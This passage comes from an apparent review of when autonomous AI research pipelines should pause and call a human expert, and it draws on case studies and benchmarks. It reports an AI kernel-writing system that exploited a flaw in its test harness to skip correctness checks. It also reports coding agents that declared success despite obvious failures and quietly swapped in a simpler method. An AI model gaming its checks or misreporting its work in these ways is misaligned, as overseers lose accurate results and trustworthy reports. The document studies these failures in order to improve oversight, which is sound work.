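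The version without kkanbu also got out of a dead end on its own. After two failed experiments, it found that the driving program the robot was learning to imitate had never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded steps. The system added sideways movement and braking to the demonstrations, which led to the score of 91.0. A stagnation trigger might have called a robotics expert after the second failure, when the system only needed to study its failures more closely.

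However, it did this inefficiently. About seven lines of research separately reached the same diagnosis before one acted on it. With kkanbu, the system carried a lesson from one line to another within a day. It also tried a wider range of ideas, including all the adjustments after training. Both are real benefits, but a shared log of failed experiments might provide the first with less effort.

Zhang and colleagues credit the written predictions, and the restrictions on what each agent may decide, with keeping both versions from merely refining whatever already scored best, as an earlier pipeline had come to do. In the version without kkanbu, one change raised the score by 2.6 points, but the system recorded it as a failure because it had set a minimum gain of 3 points.

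The comparison has serious weaknesses. A different researcher operated each version, so the operators' skill could account for some of the differences. The instructions that both versions shared already reflected the preferences stored in kkanbu. The main text says the version without kkanbu had no access to those preferences, but an appendix mentions a fixed summary of them for that version. If it had the summary, the experiment compares two ways of delivering the same judgment.

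A stored expert is also least useful when a question is unlike anything in the store. kkanbu labels answers that have little support so that other agents can send the question to a person. It labelled nine answers during the experiment, of which four were refusals and five were answers with a warning. Zhang and colleagues don't report that any of the nine questions reached a person. An unprecedented result would probably also produce a weakly supported answer, so kkanbu could not replace the expert that a plausibility-gap trigger is meant to call.

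### An agent that stepped in when progress stopped

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test of a stagnation trigger. It studied Pythia, a system that writes and rewrites its own instructions for finding a symptom in clinical notes. Pythia starts with only the name of the symptom. In each of seven rounds, it classifies 200 notes, analyses its mistakes and revises the instructions. A second set of 200 notes is used to test whether the improvements carry over to other notes.

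The researchers tested two programs that intervened in the process. A guiding agent paused the process whenever a round failed to improve on the previous one, and told the system to try a different approach. A selector agent let all seven rounds finish and then chose the version with the best score on the first 200 notes. The table gives F1 scores on the second 200 notes. F1 combines the share of true cases that the system finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1.

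| Symptom | Share of notes with it | Round 1 | Round 7, no intervention | Guiding agent | Selector agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog after Covid | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Without intervention, the system got worse at all three tasks. On brain fog, it swung between finding every case and finding none. Its accuracy was at least 95% even in the rounds where it found none, because so few notes mention the symptom. Adding the guiding agent made the brain-fog result worse. The agent produced the best score on the practice notes (0.47), but the resulting instructions found no cases in the new notes. For the other two symptoms, the guiding agent did better than seven rounds without intervention but no better than the selector.

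The selector chose the first round for all three symptoms, so its success came from discarding six rounds. For brain fog, it missed a better version from the second round, which would have scored 0.44.

These differences are based on very few patients. Only six of the 200 test notes (3%) describe brain fog. A system that finds one of the six and raises one false alarm has an F1 of 0.25, so the guiding agent's failure could depend on a single note. The results for chest pain and shortness of breath are more reliable, and they count much less against the guiding agent.

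Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary by the same group, recommends, as a general lesson, letting a chaotic process run and then picking the best outcome. It also states that the guiding agent made the swings larger, whereas Cagan and colleagues report that the agent reduced them on the practice notes. The lesson is reasonable for a guiding agent like this one, which had no medical knowledge to add. The agent had the same scores as the system and pushed the system to fit the same 200 notes more closely. It also stepped in after a single round without improvement, which is too soon when the score depends on a handful of cases.

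A clinician could have added information that wasn't in the scores, for example that patients with brain fog often complain of losing words or being unable to concentrate. CoDaS's stagnation trigger prompts the expert for that kind of suggestion and hides the performance figures, which should reduce the risk of fitting the practice data too closely. Cagan and colleagues didn't test having a human intervene. A fair test would compare the clinician's suggestion with the selector, since keeping the best earlier version takes almost no effort.

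## Observed runs: results too good, results in dispute, and searches that stalled

Nobody has run that comparison, or any other controlled test in which a trigger called in a real domain expert. The next best evidence is the records of ordinary research runs, which show who noticed a problem and how. None of the systems in those runs had CoDaS's triggers, but we can often work out whether one would have fired in time.

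### Speedups that came from the test

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, which are small programs that carry out single operations, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Training an AI model means running kernels over and over, so faster ones save a lot of money. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes Sakana's claim of "speedups as high as 10—100x" over the kernels in PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning. The original report by Lange describes the collection of kernels as "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

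One user soon measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in Sakana's code. Sakana then explained that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the program that tested the kernels, so some of them skipped the check for correct output. A kernel can be extremely fast if it doesn't have to produce the right output. Sakana's statement, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, credits users such as @main_horse with identifying the cheat. The company's chief executive said preliminary results put the real speedup closer to 10% to 100% (at most a factor of two), according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

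A plausibility-gap trigger could have fired as soon as the first of these kernels appeared, if someone had told the system what speedup to expect. An engineer who writes kernels could have supplied a limit for each operation. A GPU can only read memory and do arithmetic so fast, which sets a minimum time for most operations. If PyTorch's kernel takes five times the minimum, a hundredfold speedup is impossible, and a program can work that out without asking anyone. A single limit for all kernels would work less well. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which describes a similar, later system, warns that operations differ substantially in how hard they are to speed up, so raw speedup is an unreliable measure of quality.

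A limit on speed would still miss a kernel that exploits the test to show a speedup of 1.5, since legitimate kernels also reach that speedup. A better protection is a test that the system has had no chance to exploit, which is roughly what the users on X provided. Sakana's researchers moved in this direction in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They write that existing benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and test kernels under too few conditions. Their replacement varies the conditions and adds a step that looks for incorrect kernels.

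The case also shows a weakness in combining gates with triggers. Sakana already had an automated gate, the correctness check, but the search produced kernels that bypassed it. If a trigger is applied only to results that passed the gate, and counts passing as a sign of quality, it will be least likely to flag those kernels.

### Lucky scores and optimistic agents

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes a run in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to improve the training of a small language model. The agent changed the training script, trained the model for about ten minutes, checked the score, and kept or discarded the change. The score was the share of answer pairs on which the trained model agreed with stored judgments about which answer was better. An untrained model scores 0.500 by construction.

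In 50 experiments the agent beat that figure only once, scoring 0.508 in experiment 18. It tried to recover that result in experiment 29 but scored 0.454, yet it had kept building on experiment 18's settings. The recipe it finally kept scored 0.492, which by the agent's own measure is worse than no training.

A score of 0.508 would not have set off any sensible plausibility trigger, because the previous best was 0.484 and an earlier change had produced a jump almost as large. The loop needed a rule to rerun any experiment that set a new best score before building on it. The rerun would have taken another ten minutes and needed no human help.

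An agent can also work this out for itself. For *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues built 720 small language models with hidden decision rules to test whether interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, help predict its decisions. They then let the coding agent Claude Code spend 25.5 hours improving a program that makes such predictions. The agent's quick test, on four models, scored the same code at 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on another. That difference is larger than the improvement over the full session, from 78.0% to 83.4%. The agent noticed the problem, switched to a test on 40 models, and later repeated that test several times for each version of the program. It had an advantage over Prolific's agent because Zhong and colleagues had provided tests of different sizes.

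Sometimes the agent describes its work as better than it is. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, report four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper, three of which failed. One recurring fault they list is "overexcitement", in which the agents declared success despite obvious failures. One project was meant to combine two published methods for planning in a simulated world, but the training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps. The coding agent then replaced the combined method with a simpler standard one and called the change "vastly more efficient".

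Trehan and Chopra's pipeline had an agent to decide what to do after a failed experiment, but it seldom ran because people stopped most of the failed experiments first. A trigger that depended on the coding agent's summary would have missed the substitution. Comparing the finished code with the plan, one of the checks MatHarness gives to its Auditor, could have caught it.

### A-Lab and the question of what is new

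A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds. It then takes an X-ray diffraction pattern of the product, which software uses to identify the crystals the product contains. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

Chemists disputed this almost immediately. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the claimed products and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their two main objections were that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the predictions ignored disorder. A-Lab's target compounds had each element in its own set of positions in the crystal, but two elements often share the same positions, and the disordered version is often a known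 compound.

*Nature* published a correction in 2026. It changed "novel materials" in the corrected paper's title to "inorganic materials", according to the reference list in Shah and Kartik's paper on CARTOGRAPH. A manual re-analysis accompanied the correction and, by their count, left 4 of 40 positive claims inconclusive.

CoDaS's conflicting-evidence trigger would probably not have fired during A-Lab's run. Calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable, and A-Lab's software found them in the X-ray patterns, so the results matched the predictions the system had been given, but they conflicted with something chemists know about crystals in general. A literature agent searching for earlier reports of the same ordered compound would have found none, so the result would have looked new.

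A trigger wasn't really necessary here anyway. The furnace was slow enough, at 41 compounds in 17 days, or between two and three a day, that a crystallographer could have examined every pattern. Fixed checkpoints become impractical when a pipeline produces results every few minutes.

### An audit of 40 claims

Shah and Kartik used the corrected data to test the refusal rule in CARTOGRAPH, their system for withdrawing a conclusion when no available explanation fits. For each of the 40 claims they calculated

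ρ = √[(R/20)² + ((100 − T)/100)² + (A/100)²]

R measures the mismatch between the observed X-ray pattern and the calculated one. T is the percentage of the product that is the target compound, and A is the percentage that is the most abundant other compound. If R is 10, a product with 80% target and 15% of the other compound has a ρ of 0.56, and one with 40% target and 50% of the other compound has a ρ of 0.93. The rule flags a claim if ρ is above 0.776.

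| Rule | Flagged among 4 inconclusive claims | Flagged among 36 confirmed claims |
|---|---|---|
| All three measurements | 4 | 4 |
| X-ray mismatch only | 0 | 2 |
| Shortage of the target compound only | 4 | 4 |

The rule flagged all four inconclusive claims and four of the 36 confirmed ones. An expert would have had to look at eight claims instead of 40, and picking eight at random would have caught all four inconclusive claims only about once in 1,300 tries. The four false alarms were complex mixtures that a crystallographer might well have wanted to see.

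Shah and Kartik fixed the threshold before the full audit, but they didn't set it on separate data. They took the 95th percentile of ρ among confirmed claims that A-Lab had labelled "Success", and those claims are among the 40. Nearly all of them were therefore guaranteed to pass, so the false-alarm rate is partly built in. The detection result is fairer because the four inconclusive claims played no part in the calibration. But with only four claims, a rule that catches half of all bad claims would still catch all four one time in sixteen. When Shah and Kartik resampled the calibration claims, the threshold ranged from 0.50 to 1.09. At the low end, the product with 80% target would be flagged too.

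The audit also depends on information that A-Lab didn't have in 2023. R comes from the manual re-analysis, and choosing the calibration claims required knowing which ones people had confirmed. A live version would have to use the automated X-ray analysis that the chemists distrusted. The shortage of target compound does as well alone as all three measurements together, so a live version might still work, but only if the software estimates that shortage correctly.

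The audit also does not address the chemists' other objection. Shah and Kartik counted a claim as inconclusive only if its structure or composition was in doubt. They did not count claims where only the ordering of the atoms was in doubt, because they were asking whether A-Lab had made the target. Leeman and colleagues also asked whether the product was new, which depends heavily on the ordering.

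### When is a 15% deviation a failure?

A conflict should be easiest to recognise when a system repeats a published study, because the expected result is already known. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (Thareja, Ruth and colleagues, 2026), Claude repeated work from computer networking, molecular simulation and genomics on FABRIC, a research network with computers at 35 sites. Claude read the papers, wrote the code and ran it. A person reviewed everything, so the system didn't need triggers for pausing.

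The AI could calculate how far its results were from the published ones, but it couldn't judge whether a 15% deviation came from different hardware or meant that the reproduction had failed. Thareja and colleagues mention this only briefly, though their other results show why no percentage would be enough to tell which it was.

In the genomics study, the number of genes that one method selected differed from the original by 16% to 33%. That was acceptable because the method uses random sampling, so its results vary somewhat between runs. In one of the networking studies, a newer method of controlling traffic had a larger advantage than in the original under several conditions, reaching a factor of ten. The original conclusion, that the method helps most when network buffers are small, still held. A trigger set at 15% would have called an expert in both cases. Only one tested conclusion failed.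 The original had found that one bacterial strain differed most from the others, but the reproduction found that a different strain did. A trigger for contradictions should probably look first for changes in order like this one and treat percentage differences as secondary.

Even then, the expert's explanation may be incomplete. Thareja and colleagues attribute the changed order to missing data for one strain, but that strain was neither of the two that changed places. Their explanation works only if leaving out one strain alters the scores of the others, and they don't show that it does.

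The biologist on the project caught several errors whose causes could not have been found by comparing final numbers. The AI had run some analyses on reduced datasets, which made the results statistically meaningless. It had also chosen unsuitable statistical tests and misdescribed what groups of genes do. It couldn't tell what order to run the original scripts in until the biologist explained it. Thareja and colleagues think that several of these errors would probably have been accepted as valid without an expert.

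The expert in this case was unusually well informed, though. Berent Aldikacti, lead author of the original genomics paper, also co-wrote the FABRIC study, and the original authors reviewed the reproduced results. Another biologist might have spotted the unsuitable tests but would have had more trouble with the scripts, and for a new discovery there is no original author to ask.

Thareja and colleagues recommend that AI tools flag when they are unsure whether a deviation means failure. But an AI that runs an analysis without noticing that it has too little data has no reason to flag anything.

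### Pando: one nudge that worked

Stalled searches have the best documentation, because researchers often log what they say to an agent. Zhong and colleagues recorded 22 human inputs during the 25.5 hours of the Pando run. Most of these had little to do with research:

- 15 dealt with setup and management, such as logging in and restarting the agent after interruptions;
- 3 were pieces of code that the researchers wrote or confirmed;
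- 1 clarified a rule;
- 3 were suggestions about the direction of the research.

One of the three suggestions helped. After 21 experiments, most of them small adjustments, the researchers told the agent to "try more radical approaches". The agent itself came up with the idea of generating simple candidate rules from the data and testing them. This version was the first to beat RelP, the strongest existing interpretability method, on the 40-model test. Zhong and colleagues call the suggestion the most consequential intervention of the run.

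The second suggestion, at ten and a half hours, was to look for "ground-breaking ideas from first principle". The agent spent the next four and a half hours on approaches that all made the results worse. The third suggestion was to try a technique the agent had already considered and set aside. The agent tried it, and it didn't help.

The log lists nine milestones, counting the starting version. The table shows every gap of more than an hour between them.

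| Gap between milestones (hours:minutes into the run) | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 0:52 to 3:44 | 2 h 52 min | Candidate rules, after the first nudge |
| 3:44 to 7:21 | 3 h 37 min | The agent rewrote its instructions for finding a rule |
| 7:56 to 14:41 | 6 h 45 min | A new way of questioning the models, about four hours after the second nudge |
| 14:41 to 21:21 | 6 h 40 min | The agent shortened the information it passed on |
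| 21:21 to 25:32 | 4 h 11 min | A bug fix that left the score unchanged |

The first gap, which the nudge appears to have ended, was the shortest. A later gap lasted more than twice as long, and nothing in the log attributes its end to a human suggestion. So the agent could leave a plateau by itself, and might have done so the first time.

The nudge came after experiment 21, and the agent used new testing code from experiment 22 onward. The researchers had noticed that the agent was leaving its GPUs partly idle, so they rewrote the code to run about five times faster. The nudge seems the likelier cause of a change in direction, but the faster tests would have let the agent try bolder ideas in less time.

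A stagnation trigger like the one in CoDaS, with RelP as its baseline, would have worked at first, because the agent failed to beat RelP for almost four hours. But once the candidate rules beat RelP, the trigger would never have fired again, even during the two gaps of more than six hours. The baseline therefore has to rise with the best score so far.

### A plateau of 29 experiments

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent a much longer task. The agent designed an unusual type of image-recognition network over about ten weeks and 2,400 hours of GPU time. It tested one change at a time and kept only those that improved accuracy.

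The gains clearly shrank over the first phase. Four of the first six changes improved the result, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Five of the next seven did so by 0.3 points. Only six of the following 29 experiments succeeded, by less than 0.2 points each. The agent kept proposing plausible adjustments to the settings and, according to Safdar and Saadeldin, didn't detect that this approach was exhausted.

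The researchers ended the plateau by giving the agent access to published papers, letting it change the code more freely, and requiring it to cite earlier work or state that an idea was its own. The share of experiments that changed code, and not just settings, rose from 5% to 76%. Accuracy had risen by about one point over the 29 experiments on the plateau, and it rose by about one and a half points over the next 21. The average gain per experiment therefore roughly doubled, a much smaller change than the increase in the share of experiments that changed code.

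A counter of consecutive failures might have missed this plateau, because about one experiment in five succeeded and each success would have reset the count to zero. A rule based on the total gain over the last ten experiments would have been more likely to detect it, because that gain fell from more than 20 points at the start to about a third of a point.

Two of the nine recorded interventions were later attempts to make the agent bolder. During the second phase, the researchers noticed another plateau and told the agent to prioritize structural changes over settings. Before the third phase, they required bold hypotheses and supplied five example directions. The agent tried versions of all five. Only 2 of its 18 experiments in that phase succeeded, and the better one raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%.

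Safdar and Saadeldin say that people made no tactical decisions, such as which idea to test. That slightly overstates the system's independence, because the better of the two successes used low-rank attention, a way of simplifying one of the network's calculations, and low-rank factorisation was one of the five directions on the researchers' list. They acknowledge that the list shaped the direction of the work. The human input here contained expert knowledge, unlike Pando's successful nudge.

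The agent's notes from the end of the third phase are the most useful part of the record for anyone designing a trigger. It wrote repeatedly that the search had stalled, and once told itself to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family". Yet it kept proposing small variations on the same design for five experiments in a row, all of which failed. The agent had recognised the problem, but nothing in its procedure made it pause in response. A program that searched the notes for such statements could have called someone much earlier.

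### Five minutes of guidance

Something similar happened in Prolific's run. After experiment 10, the agent wrote that it should look in new directions, including LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. It never tried LoRA in the remaining 40 experiments.

After the run, Prolific's researchers showed the results to the same model in an ordinary conversation and asked it to take stock and propose something the loop hadn't explored. It suggested LoRA and a filter that kept only training examples in which one answer was clearly better than the other. It then proposed a second version with a larger add-on. The researchers estimate they spent about five minutes on guidance.

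Prolific then asked about 300 people to compare answers from the models without knowing which model had written them.

| Recipe | Where it came from | Automatic score | Share of comparisons won against the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Autonomous run, default recipe | 0.464 | 52.7% (44–61) |
| B | Autonomous run, final best | 0.492 | 52.1% (43–61) |
| C | Conversation | 0.628 | 66.4% (58–74) |
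| D | Conversation, larger add-on | 0.648 | 59.7% (51–68) |

Only C and D clearly beat the untrained model, and D's margin was narrow. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that automatic scores are not enough and that people should judge the results. This matters most for its argument that participants ranked C above D while the automatic score ranked D above C, because C and D were statistically indistinguishable in direct comparisons. The interest is less of a concern for the evidence that the conversation helped, since the automatic score shows the same large gain.

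It is less clear what helped. The recipes from the conversation changed both the training method and the data. The conversation also had a different format from the loop, and it let the model look back over a complete set of results. Prolific didn't vary the prompt, so its results don't show which features of the prompt mattered.

A stagnation trigger could have fired early. The untrained model's score of 0.500 is the natural baseline, and the first 17 experiments, about three hours of work, all fell short of it. But if the trigger had been set to wait for more than 17 failed experiments, the lucky 0.508 in experiment 18 would have reset the count or switched the trigger off.

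Calling a domain expert would probably have been excessive, since, as Prolific points out, anyone with experience of running agents could have given the same prompt. The company suggests building such a review into the loop, either after a set number of experiments or when progress stops. The system should review its own notes first, including ideas it never tried, and ask an expert only if that fails. CoDaS's trigger goes straight to the expert. That may be right for a biomarker search, where a clinician can suggest a measurement the system has never considered, but neither Prolific's run nor Pando's directly supports it.

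### Missing runs and missing comparisons

All of these cases reached the public through some kind of selection. The CUDA Engineer's error came out because Sakana had released its kernels and outsiders tested them. A company that published only the speedups might never have heard about the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems doing something unexpected, and notes that such stories mostly circulate informally among researchers. Because the collection consists of surprising events, it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

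For stalled searches, the bias probably favours human help, because researchers are more likely to write about a five-minute suggestion that transformed a project than one that did nothing. Pando's log is valuable partly because it includes two suggestions that did nothing. Without records of unremarkable runs, nobody can calculate how many false alarms or misses a trigger would produce. The A-Lab audit covers a complete set of positive claims, and Trehan and Chopra describe all four of their attempts, but these are small sets from one laboratory and one pipeline.

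The other gap is that each run happened only once. Safdar and Saadeldin did not run a comparison without the new tools, and they changed the tools, permissions and instructions together. Prolific never let its loop continue for another 50 experiments. Pando's longer plateaus suggest that waiting sometimes works, though it takes several hours.

A software run, unlike a laboratory experiment, can be copied at the moment it stalls. Researchers could make twenty copies, send a suggestion to ten of them, and let the other ten continue without it. Pando's 78 versions cost about $600 in model fees, or roughly $8 each. At that price, ten further experiments in each of the twenty copies would cost around $1,500.

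## Tests of whether the right moment to interrupt can be detected

Copying a run when it stalls only works if something can detect the stall. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) tested four kinds of trigger on software agents fixing bugs. None of them worked well, and the people who hand-marked the right moments to interrupt hardly agreed with one another.

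### Four kinds of trigger

Modgil used five recorded runs of 28 to 59 actions each, in which an agent repaired faults in astropy, a software library for astronomers. Three annotators read one 56-action run and marked where someone should have told the agent to pause, reflect on alternatives, or clarify what it didn't understand. The other four runs have no labels, so they can show how often a trigger fires but not whether it fires at the right time.

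Some of the triggers rely on HEART, a program that converts an agent's actions into scores for 18 emotions, as if the agent were a human developer. The four kinds were:

- a threshold on an emotion score, such as frustration of at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1;
- a combination of emotion scores and recent actions, such as the same command three times in five actions with at least two errors;
- a search of the agent's written reasoning for phrases that suggest hedging or going in circles;
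- a language model that reads the annotators' instructions and judges each action.

Modgil set all the thresholds beforehand and never tuned them. Modgil gives detailed results only for the first and last kinds. Three models served as judges, and each received either the agent's last three thoughts or the whole run so far.

| Judge | History | Pause | Reflect | Clarify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Either | Never fired | Never fired | Never fired |
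| GPT-5.4 | Three thoughts | Never fired | 2 firings, none correct | 2 firings, none correct |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole run | 8 firings, F1 0.17 | 18 firings, F1 0.09 | 13 firings, none correct |
| Claude | Three thoughts | 7 firings, none correct | 13 firings, F1 0.22 | 12 firings, F1 0.14 |
| Claude | Whole run | 4 firings, none correct | 18 firings, F1 0.17 | 8 firings, F1 0.20 |

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of firings that are correct and recall is the share of marked moments that the trigger catches. In the best cell of the table, Claude called for reflection 13 times and caught two of the five moments that the main annotator had marked. Its precision was 15% and its recall 40%, which gives an F1 of 0.22. This is barely better than the 0.16 that a trigger firing at every action would have scored.

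The paper's abstract gives a range of about 0.17 to 0.40 for the stronger models, which makes the results look better than the table does. An earlier Claude run scored 0.55 on reflection, but a later run with an identical setup scored the 0.22. None of these numbers is stable, because each score rests on only one or two correct firings.

Judging was also expensive: this one run, judged with both kinds of history, cost $13.87 with GPT-5.4 and $1.19 with the small model. The GPT-5.4 cost is close to the model fees for an entire AutoResearchClaw run, so using a judge at every action could cost as much as the research. Modgil's figure of 90 times the cost compares GPT-5.4 with the small model's first, cheaper test, which used only the short history.

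### How a trigger gets stuck

The threshold triggers failed for the simpler reason that frustration rose and never came back down. It starts at 0.10, and each sign of trouble adds a little. In the five runs it passed 0.7 between the 12th and 21st actions, and the condition "frustration is at least 0.7" then stayed true until the end. In the longest run, that rule fired on 47 of 59 actions. Across all five runs, the three threshold rules fired on 39% to 83% of actions. Modgil calls this the State Saturation Trap. A higher threshold would only have made the rule start firing later.

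Modgil first attributed the result to the agents, which seemed never to recover from a setback, but later published a correction. The frustration signal was supposed to fade with time, but a programming error prevented this, and none of the program's eight rules could lower it. The agents wrote things that sounded like recovery on 21 of the 218 steps, but the program could not register them. The study therefore shows what happens to any signal that can only rise, and provides no evidence about whether agents recover.

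Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, replayed 20 runs with different delays between actions, using a trigger based on a frustration score whose excess halves every 150 seconds. Even with this decay, the trigger didn't single out particular moments to interrupt. It fired a median of 18 times per run when the delay was one second or less, and almost never when the delay was a minute or more. Real delays in a small test agent had a median of 1.5 seconds, well inside the range where the trigger stays on.

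Having the trigger fire only when the score rose past the threshold fixed most of this. The trigger then couldn't fire again until the score had dropped below 0.5. It fired zero to three times per run in every condition.

Several signals in a research pipeline could get stuck in the same way. The total number of failed rounds never goes down. On the plateau that Safdar and Saadeldin recorded, 23 of 29 experiments failed, so a rule to ask after five failures in total would have triggered by the eleventh experiment at the latest and stayed on through every later success. The best score so far can also get stuck, because once a leak pushes it above the expected range, it stays there even if all later results are ordinary. A plausibility-gap trigger should therefore test each new result separately.

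A failure count can reset to zero after an improvement or after the expert has answered. A system can also measure the rate of change, such as the total gain over the last ten experiments. But a low rate of change can persist too. One of Modgil's later triggers looked for a high score that wasn't recovering, and it fired on 26% to 88% of the actions after saturation. A stagnation trigger should probably ask once when the gain falls below its limit, then wait until progress has resumed before it can ask again. (SmartPause, which learns from approvals, can get stuck in the off position instead.)

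Signals that fade with time work poorly in pipelines, because one step may take seconds and the next a day in a furnace. The same setting could trigger the alarm constantly during computing and not at all during laboratory work. Making the signal fade with the number of experiments instead avoids this.

### Three annotators and 56 actions

The improved triggers still didn't match the annotators. Only two of their nine firings fell on an action that at least two annotators had flagged, and both came from the trigger that was on much of the time. The annotators also disagreed with each other. Annotator A flagged 8 actions, B flagged 6 and C flagged 15. Six actions got flags from two annotators, and none got flags from all three.

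Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. A and B gave the same verdict on 48 of the 56 actions, or 85.7%, but because both left most actions unflagged, they would have agreed on 78.1% by chance. Their kappa was therefore 0.35. For A and C it was 0.09. For B and C, who had no flagged action in common, it was −0.18, which is worse than chance.

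Krippendorff's alpha, which Kim and colleagues used for the CoDaS reviewers, can measure agreement among all three people at once. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.05 for when to interrupt. It was also low for the kind of interruption, at 0.23 for "reflect" and −0.11 for "clarify". "Pause" gave no useful value because C never chose it. One annotator's first attempt marked 53 of the 56 actions "clarify", so Modgil discarded it and explained the task again.

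One run and three annotators are too few to show how much experts disagree in general. The scoring is also strict. If one annotator flags action 42 and another flags action 43, they count as disagreeing, although pausing one action later would usually work just as well. A research pipeline has fewer possible pause points to disagree about, because its triggers mostly concern a result or a round of search.

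Some research triggers also depend on measurable events that nobody needs to annotate, such as a score outside an expected range or five rounds without a gain. Conflicting-evidence triggers are harder, because someone has to decide whether a contradiction is fundamental. Counting false alarms and misses for any trigger requires deciding which pauses were needed. If experts can't agree on that, it may be better to look at what happened afterwards.

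### Errors that agents fix by themselves

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 recorded runs of agents that use websites and desktop programs, and checked whether the agent later fixed each error without help. The agents fixed 725 of them, about half. The typical repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78. Interrupting the agent at every error would often have been unnecessary, because it was about to fix the problem itself.

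Duan and colleagues then trained a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would fix it. The program's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for fixed and unfixed errors, was 73% to 74% for the three agents tested. It caught 59% to 75% of the errors that went unfixed, and about 70% of its warnings were right. These results are much better than Modgil's, partly because the target is an observable outcome. But the program started from errors that somebody had already found, and the researchers never tested whether an interruption would have helped.

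The same approach could work for stalled searches, where a record of many runs would show which ones recovered. It would work less well for molecule M, the drug breakdown product in the kidney example, because nothing prompts the pipeline to recheck a result that looks excellent, so the error is neither fixed nor recorded. The label would have to come from follow-up tests on new patients.

### Whether agents ask when something is missing

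A designer could also let the agent decide when to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough test of this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing essential information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. One database task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agents could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about the gaps.

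The results for the database tasks were as follows. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about | Share of its questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
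| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9% when it had to ask. The solve rates somewhat understate how well the agents ask, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four in about 14% of attempts. Still, the GPT models asked about fewer than a quarter of the gaps in the database tasks, and newer models would have to be much better at this before a pipeline could rely on them to ask.

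Most gaps became apparent only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude read the task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A fixed checkpoint at the start would presumably miss many gaps too, although a person might notice more than the model did.

Models didn't always ask a question when they noticed a problem. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent similarly wrote that its search had stalled but carried on. Trinh and colleagues made a smaller model better at asking questions by rewarding relevant ones and penalising irrelevant ones. The model also solved more tasks, and training on database tasks helped with programming too.

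Models also differ in how readily they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that, in a test with incomplete workplace tasks, GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came around halfway through on average. A pipeline that lets the model decide when to ask could therefore ask much less often after a change of model.

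In all these tests, someone had deliberately created the gap and knew the answer. The blood-marker search has complete instructions but lacks a record of who took which drug, and nothing in the task indicates that such a record matters.

### Judging research without an answer key

Deciding whether a finding is implausible takes research judgment, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a form of it. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Models had to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

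The best model, Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick it 77% of the time, based on scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. Nearly all the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

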